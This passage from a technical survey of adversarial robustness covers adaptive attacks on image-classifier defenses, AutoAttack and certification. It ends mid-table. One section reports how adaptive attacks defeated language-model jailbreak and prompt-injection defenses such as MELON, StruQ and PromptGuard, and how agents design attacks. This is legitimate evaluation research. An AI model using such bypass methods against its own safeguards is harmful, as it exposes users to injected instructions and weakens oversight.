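The new attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step to estimate the slope over a wider region. The designers of k-WTA had reported robust accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinary network with k-WTA and 50.0% for an adversarially trained network with k-WTA. The attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher robust accuracy than 0.16%, so adding k-WTA had made the network less robust.

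### One detector from defense to attack

Another of the thirteen defenses is a detector that Kevin Roth and others proposed in 2019 in a paper called "The Odds are Odd". It assumes that random noise affects adversarial examples more than ordinary images. The detector classifies the input, adds noise to it many times, and measures how far the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks on average. If z(x) are the logits, y is the predicted class and i is another class, it computes

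[z(x)_y − z(x)_i] − average over noise of [z(x + noise)_y − z(x + noise)_i]

and rejects the input if this exceeds a threshold for any i. The designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

The table shows why standard attacks fail, using invented numbers and a threshold of 2.

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
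| Ordinary image | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepted |
| Smallest perturbation that changes the label | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 | Rejected |
| PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 | Rejected |

An attack that minimizes the perturbation stops next to the decision boundary, so noise easily pushes the image back into its original class. PGD goes far past the boundary, but it makes the network much more confident than it is about real images, and noise removes much of that extra confidence. The designers had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong label more stable, but its lead over the other labels before noise is added is still abnormally large.

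A successful attack therefore needs an image with a normal lead, neither too small nor too large. Tramèr and colleagues produced one as follows:

1. Pick an ordinary image x_t from a different class and record its logits.
2. Use PGD to change the attacked image x′ so that its logits match them, by minimizing ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².
3. To make the match hold under noise as well, average the gradient of this objective over many random draws.

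With the first two steps alone, the classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version that used more computation, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. With the third step it caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary images.

The designers' attack failed because raising its loss beyond a certain point made the attack less likely to succeed. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label, but the detector rejects images classified with too much confidence. More steps, more restarts or even a perfect optimizer would not have helped. This is different from gradient masking, where the loss has the right maximum but the attack can't find it. It also explains why reusing attacks is risky, since this detector catches the kind of high-confidence images that got past the LID detector.

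Matching logits may not work if the detector is attached to an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make such a network's logits match those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues leave that combination for the reader to work out.

From all thirteen cases they drew advice that works as a checklist for anyone testing a defense:

- Attack the complete defense, including any preprocessing, or something very close to it. Don't add extra terms to the loss unless simpler attacks fail.
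- Look for the few components that matter. One complicated defense ended by computing log(exp(y)), which should return y unchanged but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step broke the defense.
- Choose an objective that is easy to optimize, such as a specific wrong class or the logits of another image.
- Check that a higher loss always means a stronger attack.
- Try different optimizers, including ones that use no gradients, and run them long enough.
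- If the defense includes adversarial training, use a strong attack during training, and compare the result with adversarial training alone.

Submitting the same image repeatedly is the simplest test of a defense, and it can be effective. One defense drew random numbers each time it classified an image, and it misclassified unaltered test images with a probability of 5% to 10%. An attacker could resubmit an image until the defense misclassified it, as with diffusion purifiers.

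### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for each defense takes skill and time, and the results are hard to compare across papers. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a standard test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time. It makes a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
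- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation in much the same way as DeepFool. It also makes nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The first three take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the designers had measured with a version of PGD that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation.

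The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under attack at ε = 8/255 (0.031 for k-WTA).

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
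| Jacobian regularization | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-WTA | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Every attack in the set does badly on some model. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-WTA, leaving its accuracy at the clean 79.28%, while Square Attack did better on that model than any attack that uses gradients. Accuracy under all the attacks combined is often lower than under the best single attack because the attacks succeed on different images. The ordinary PGD-trained network lost only three points, and several defenses that had been reported as better turned out to be considerably worse.

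For models with random components, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. All nine randomized models in the study scored lower than their papers reported, seven by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that predates most of the defenses it tests, so it is not adaptive, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. It greatly overstated the robustness of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

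### RobustBench's rules and the case of MeanSparse

The RobustBench leaderboard is based on AutoAttack, so it is only as reliable as AutoAttack is on the models it lists. It therefore generally accepts only classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are not zero everywhere, whose output is always the same for the same input, and which do not run an optimization loop while classifying. These rules exclude most designs that cause shattered, random or vanishing gradients. A purifier that adds random noise or searches for a similar image breaks at least one of them. It might still be robust, but its AutoAttack score would be poor evidence of that.

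Some defenses still get misleadingly high scores. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model and ranks models by it. A model with a component based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers also used adversarial images made against the model it was built from. More restarts of Auto-PGD and Square Attack lowered the k-WTA model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

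MeanSparse shows how a small change to a model can raise its score without good evidence that it is more robust. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start with an adversarially trained network and leave its weights unchanged. They insert a new step before each activation function, the simple nonlinear function in each layer. The step works on each channel, a group of values that come from the same filter:

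1. Run the training images through the network once, and record the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. When classifying, replace any value within ασ of μ by μ itself, and leave all other values alone.

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. The team tried several values of the constant α and kept one that gave high robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Adding the defense to the best model on the leaderboard raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record.

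But the new step is flat around the mean. Suppose μ = 0 and ασ = 0.25. Values of 0.20 and 0.21 both become 0, so the gradient through this step is zero there. If the attacker pushes the value to 0.26, it passes through unchanged, and the output jumps from 0 to 0.26. The perturbation can still have an effect, but the attacker can't use the gradient to find it. Choosing the α that scores best against Auto-PGD also favors values that make more of the gradient zero, whether or not they make the network more robust.

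Amini and colleagues acknowledged that MeanSparse masks gradients and gave two reasons to think that it also improves robustness. On a smaller network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack whose loss also penalizes changes to values in the flat region, so that the attack relies on the other values. This lowered the same network's accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the original network's 51.56%.

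This adaptive attack bypasses the flat regions instead of trying to push values out of them. It uses BPDA, which calculates the gradient as if an awkward step returned its input unchanged, so it needs no extra term. According to RobustBench, Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced the record model's score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% it had before MeanSparse modified it. A second model also fell below its original score. MeanSparse had raised it from 71.07% to 72.08%, and BPDA lowered it to 68.94%.

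These figures don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because they are all upper bounds and a better attack might lower the figures for the original models too. But there is no longer evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness.

### Whole curves and attack paths

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at only one perturbation limit, ε. They replace it with a set of minimum-size attacks, which estimate robust accuracy at every ε.

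To build the set, they started with seven attack algorithms and a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model per image. They repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack would improve the overall result most per pass. They used 17 robust models to decide the allocation and tested it on 13 others. The table compares the largest set with AutoAttack on those 13 models.

| Norm | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at AutoAttack's usual ε | Mean difference in accuracy at that ε |
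|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the new set is clearly better under ℓ2 and slightly worse at the ℓ∞ limits that most papers use. Its main advantage is that it gives a curve of accuracy against ε, since a model's rank can depend on the ε chosen. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

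However, the set contains only gradient-based attacks, so it lacks an attack like Square Attack that could reveal masked gradients. The team also scores each set by how close it comes to the best result from its own pool of attacks. If a defense defeated the whole pool, it would look robust and the set would still get a nearly perfect score. The team suggests rejecting a new defense early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older defense's curve after 12,000. This is a sensible way to save time, but both curves are upper bounds, and a better attack on the older defense could reverse the order. The method is useful for comparing models whose gradients are useful to an attacker, but it can't replace an adaptive attack.

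The other proposal is to look at how a model behaves during an attack as well as at the result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. He trained one copy on PGD attacks with ε = 0.1 and another with ε = 0.2. Under attacks with ε = 0.2, their robust accuracy was 8.35% and 68.24% respectively, but their average loss rose almost identically during the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. The models differed more clearly in the step at which each image was first misclassified. He concludes that smooth loss curves are not evidence of robustness.

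The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is weak support for it. Durgule recorded the loss curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so their curves should be similar too. The number of steps before an error is also not independent of robust accuracy, since the share of images a network classifies correctly at every step is its accuracy under that attack. And looking at the attack's path should help most with networks designed to mask their gradients, which neither of these was. The jumping loss of k-WTA, for example, led Tramèr's team to a working attack. A record of the attack's path is therefore most useful for finding faults in the attack.

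### Can AI agents design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed program like AutoAttack. It is a much weaker argument against relying on an AI agent, a language model that can read a paper, write and run code, and revise its approach when an attack fails.

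*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can design attacks against specific defenses. The agent gets a description of a defense and its code, and has to produce images that defeat it. Anyone can check the result by running the defense on the images. One part of the benchmark has 24 defenses from an online course on evaluating robustness, whose designers rewrote real ideas to make them easy to analyze. The other has 51 implementations from public research code.

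| Agent | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Both parts include defenses from the research literature, so much of the gap probably comes from the code. Research code is often badly organized and poorly documented, and an agent must understand it before attacking the defense. The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defenses.

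People have trouble with this code too. In the first version of the benchmark paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report searching more than 600,000 papers and finding 211 varied defenses with public code. Most still did not run after a few hours of work, and the benchmark included only 46 papers. Many published defenses are therefore hard to test independently.

The scores warrant some caution. The agents may have seen published attacks on some of these defenses during training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. The benchmark also contains simplified versions of some defenses, so breaking one doesn't always refute the original paper. Finally, the agents are from 2024 and 2025, and models have since become much better at programming, so 37% is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

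The strong form of the 2020 claim was wrong by 2025, because agents could design working attacks for most of the simple cases and more than a third of the real ones. The narrower claim, that a person or an agent has to study each defense, still holds. When an agent fails to break a defense, that is only limited evidence that the defense is robust, as with any other failed attack.

### Defenses for language models

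Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, to make it act against its user. By 2025 researchers had proposed many defenses, but most researchers tested them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs and little computing time. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the practice in image classification a decade earlier.

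The team attacked twelve defenses with four methods. One follows gradients, one uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and one repeatedly modifies attacks and keeps the promising ones. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives results for the automated attacks. Success rates are not directly comparable across defenses, because the team used the test from each defense's original paper where it could.

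| Approach | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
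| A hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time on the same standard set of tasks for AI agents. As with image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks did not make the models resistant to new ones.

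Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker defeat it, as tests of MELON showed. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same actions again, they must come from instructions hidden in the material, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

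Automated attacks are weaker on text than on images because text is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount in whatever direction the gradient gives. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. An attacker can compute a gradient for these numbers, but following it usually leads to numbers that don't match any token. Suppose each token is represented by a single number, with the current token at 0.2 and the next available one at 0.9. A gradient step to 0.3 rounds back to 0.2, so nothing changes. Jumping to 0.9 goes far beyond the region where the gradient is accurate, so the new token may have a very different effect from the one the gradient predicted.

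The search also takes a lot of compute. GCG, a well-known attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize 20 tokens, while AutoAttack needs a few thousand passes per image. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

People are still better at attacking language models than the automated methods in the study. On a selected set of tasks and defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Automated methods do better on images, because nobody can find a good pixel perturbation by hand. A low success rate for an automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same result for PGD on an image classifier.

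Success is also harder to define for attacks on text. An image attack succeeds if it stays within a distance ε of the original image and the model mislabels the result. Jailbreak prompts have no similar limit, and someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but that model can be fooled too, and an automated attack may learn to exploit it instead of breaking the defense. Nasr's team therefore checked all of its successful attacks by hand.

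## Proving that no small perturbation works

A defense that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proof that, for a particular input, no perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the model's output. The proof holds whatever algorithm the attacker uses, including ones not yet invented.

A model's certified accuracy at a limit ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. This is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under attack, and 450 of these have a certificate. Its true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, because it is unknown whether the model is robust on the other 150.

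*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from being provably robust. A simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. An adversarially trained network may resist every perturbation within the limit even though nobody can prove it.

### Checking every case

Exact verification either proves that no permitted perturbation changes the label or finds one that does. It is possible for networks with ReLUs because each ReLU is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output equals its input). If we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and finding the worst perturbation is easy.

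Consider a network with one input x and two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.3). Its score is a − b − 0.15, and a positive score means class A. If x is 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the attacker can choose any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Both neurons receive positive inputs throughout this range, so the score is x − (x − 0.3) − 0.15 = 0.15 everywhere and the label cannot change.

If x is 0.3 instead, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and the verifier has to check two cases. Below 0.3 the second neuron is off and the score is x − 0.15, which is at least 0.05. Above 0.3 both neurons are on and the score is 0.15. The label doesn't change in either case.

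With k neurons that could be either on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so 40 such neurons are enough for a trillion. Verifiers avoid most of this work by using branch and bound. They first compute a quick lower bound on the correct class's lead, and split a neuron into its two cases only if the bound is too low to prove that the correct class always wins. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially. In 2017 Guy Katz and others proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) noted that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and worked at that size only if training had restricted what the network could learn.

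Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are very hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer network on ten-step PGD, and it kept 41.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified none of the first 500 test images. At 2/255, accuracy under attack was 73.3% and certified accuracy was 1.2%. The network may well be robust on many of these images, but the verifier ran out of time before proving it.

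### Passing intervals through the network

A much cheaper method computes a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. If a neuron's inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, and it has weights wᵢ and a constant b, its value before the ReLU is at least

Σ wᵢlᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over negative weights) + b.

Swapping the l's and u's gives the upper bound. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero, which gives the input ranges for the next layer. If the final lower bound on the correct class's lead is positive, the input has a certificate.

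In the two-neuron example with x between 0.4 and 0.6, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The lower bound on the score is therefore 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the upper bound is 0.35. The true score is always 0.15, but the method gives no certificate because the lower bound is negative. That bound combines the lowest value of a, which occurs at x = 0.4, with the highest value of b, which occurs at x = 0.6, although x can't be both at once. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer, so the intervals for a deep network are often far too wide to be useful.

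The verifier can tighten the bounds in two ways. It can split the range at x = 0.5 and treat each half separately, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 in both halves, enough for a certificate. It can also bound each neuron by a linear function of x instead of a constant, so that the x in a cancels the x in b. Both methods take more computation.

Alternatively, the trainer can produce a network for which simple intervals work well. Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow, and lowers that. This is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas the loss under PGD is a lower bound. Tighter bounds might seem better for this purpose, but the loosest ones have worked best because they give a smoother loss that is easier to optimize. Training on intervals alone lowers clean accuracy a great deal. Recent methods therefore mix the two losses, for example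 as

(1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_interval.

De Palma uses a similar mixture and also trains the network's last hidden layer to resemble that of an adversarially trained network. The table gives his CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ limits.

| Limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |

At 8/255 the lower and upper bounds differ by little more than a percentage point, so the true robust accuracy of these networks is known almost exactly. But that accuracy is low, and the PGD-trained network of the same design had 78.2% clean accuracy. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), plain interval training is still among the best methods at 8/255 when clean accuracy is the priority, while mixed methods are better for certified accuracy.

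### Limiting how much a network can magnify a change

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance d never changes its list of class scores by more than L·d. If the highest two scores at x are z₁ and z₂, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

(z₁ − z₂) / (√2·L)

can change the label. The factor √2 appears because the attacker does best by lowering one score and raising the other equally. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the certified radius is 0.99. It takes only one pass through the network to compute.

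For an ordinary network, this certificate is almost useless because the radius it guarantees is so small. Szegedy's team calculated a bound of almost 800,000 for AlexNet, so even a lead of 10 would give a radius of about 0.00001. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the whole network does too.

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W magnifies a change by at most the largest singular value of W. Dividing W by this number gives a constant of 1, but such a layer may shrink most changes. After many layers, the class scores then differ too little for a useful certificate. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

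- Add a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW departs from the identity matrix. This gets close to orthogonality but does not guarantee it.
- Train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights. This matrix exponential is orthogonal for every θ.
- Start with orthogonal weights and change the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

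The network must also learn to produce large leads, because a network trained only for accuracy would give valid certificates with radii close to zero. One suitable loss is max(0, √2·L·ε − lead), which penalizes any lead too small for a certificate of radius ε.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. They then replaced convolutions with a simpler operation that shifts some channels by one position, and used orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. With generated training images, their network reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255.

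This approach doesn't yet extend to the transformers used in language models. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so the effect of a small change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Most Lipschitz networks give ℓ2 certificates, but SortNet is designed for ℓ∞. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that SortNet does particularly well on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 but is less competitive at smaller limits.

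### Randomized smoothing

All these methods depend on the structure of the network. Randomized smoothing instead treats the network as a black box and builds a new classifier around it. This smoothed classifier assigns x the label that the original network, called the base classifier, gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if the base classifier gives the top class to at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

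R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33, so R ≈ 1.16. With p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64, and with p = 0.6 it is only 0.13.

The proof considers the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. Suppose there are two classes, and all that the defender knows is that class A gets a share p of the noisy copies of x. A perturbation δ moves the center of the noise from x to x + δ. The share of A falls most if the images labeled A are those that the move makes rarest. How much rarer an image becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ and class A on the side that the noise moves away from. For this classifier, the share of A after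 the move is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution below t standard deviations. This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the share of A is at least 91% after a perturbation of length 0.5 and at least 63% after one of length 1. At 1.16 it may be down to 50%.

Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network. It also can't be improved without further information, because the linear classifier changes its label just beyond R.

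### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
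4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), using the bound for p. Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.990 and the radius is 1.16 for σ = 0.5. If the same share of only 1,000 copies got that label, the bound would be about 0.978 and the radius about 1.0. Sampling also limits the radius that the defender can certify to about 3.8σ, which is the result when all 100,000 copies agree.

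Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates may be wrong on average. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker could also make the classifier abstain more often by choosing a perturbation that splits the votes almost evenly.

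More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images so that it could recognize them. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, they certified 49% of images with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%.

Because the theorem holds for any base classifier, the defender can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary network and treat the two together as the base classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) did this with a diffusion model and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71.1%. DiffPure combines the same two components but has no proof of robustness. Carlini and colleagues remove all the noise in one step, which is faster than repeated denoising and gave more accurate labels. Even so, at the reported 1.5 seconds per noisy copy, the 10,000 copies for one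 ImageNet certificate would take about four hours on one data-center processor.

The denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and returns an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjusted the noise by a gradient step to make these errors worse, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. On a sample of only 100 ImageNet images, they certified 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

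### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

These radii can look larger than they are. If an attacker may change each of d input values by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach ε√d. For a 224 × 224 color image, √d is about 388, so changing every value by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers only a small part of what that limit allows. If the attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers a change of 0.0013 per value, or a third of one step on the 255-step scale. In an ordinary image file, where values change by whole steps, changing 11% of the values by one step reaches the certified radius.

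Certifying a radius of 6.1 with p = 0.99 would take noise with σ = 2.6, more than twice the full range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because a person or network can average over neighboring pixels, but they used values of σ only up to 1.

On small images the conversion is much more favorable. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, with 91.2% clean accuracy. This implies at least 65.5% certified accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, slightly more than De Palma's 64.4%, with much higher clean accuracy. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also notes that converted ℓ2 guarantees have given some of the best certified results under ℓ∞. However,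 De Palma's certificates have no chance of sampling error, and his network used neither a diffusion model nor a classifier pretrained on other images. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is much harder for smoothing because it requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Even at a radius of 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Certified and measured robustness

The table compares recent certified accuracies with accuracy under attack at the same norm and radius. RobustBench has no ImageNet ranking under ℓ2.

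| Data set and limit | Certified accuracy | Method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 64.4% | Interval bounds (De Palma) | 73.3% (his PGD-trained network) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.1% | Interval bounds (De Palma) | 73.7% (top of RobustBench) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 62.8% | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 76.4% (average of 20 RobustBench models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.5 | 74% | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | No ranking |
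| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | 64% | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | No ranking |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | No ranking |

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is moderate at small radii but very large at the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, where certified accuracy is less than half of accuracy under attack. Part of this gap must come from differences between the networks, since De Palma's certified networks score only 36.4% under attack. Making them easy to verify sacrifices a lot of real robustness. The models that do best under attack may also be less robust than they look.

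On ImageNet at radius 1.0, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as the Lipschitz network. But smoothing relies on a large pretrained classifier and diffusion model, and it needs thousands of passes per certificate instead of one.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees only that a label is stable, so an incorrect label can be certified too. If a network labels an unaltered photograph of a dog "frog", a certificate for that image guarantees that the network will also label every nearby image "frog". Certified accuracy excludes such cases because researchers know the correct labels of the test images, but a deployed classifier's inputs come without correct labels.

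The guarantee also covers only the norm and radius in the proof. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or photographing the object in different light changes many pixels by far more than any of these radii, so the certificates don't apply. They also don't establish whether a norm limit describes what attackers do. A certificate for one prediction doesn't automatically cover an agent that makes many decisions in a row.

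Even within the certified radius, the proof may not hold for the program that runs. The theorems assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find inputs that violated the robustness claims of an exact verifier. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a stronger attack, whose adversarial examples lie inside the certified radius of the original input. It recommends computing certificates with interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding, which gives a range certain to contain the true value.

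Small errors can matter for Lipschitz networks because the layers' constants multiply. If rounding left each of 100 matrices with a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.105, which would make the certified radii about 10% too large. Hu and colleagues train with low-precision 16-bit numbers and approximate the matrix exponential, though they restore orthogonality after every pass through the data. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this gap between the proof and the running program.

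## What a robustness score does not measure

Even an exact figure for robust accuracy would apply to only one data set, one norm and one perturbation limit. Robust models do much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, and changing the norm can make an even bigger difference.

### A different norm

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested large CIFAR-10 networks under three norms, then trained each network for three more epochs on a mixture of attacks. In the table, an image counts toward the last column only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks.

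| Network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
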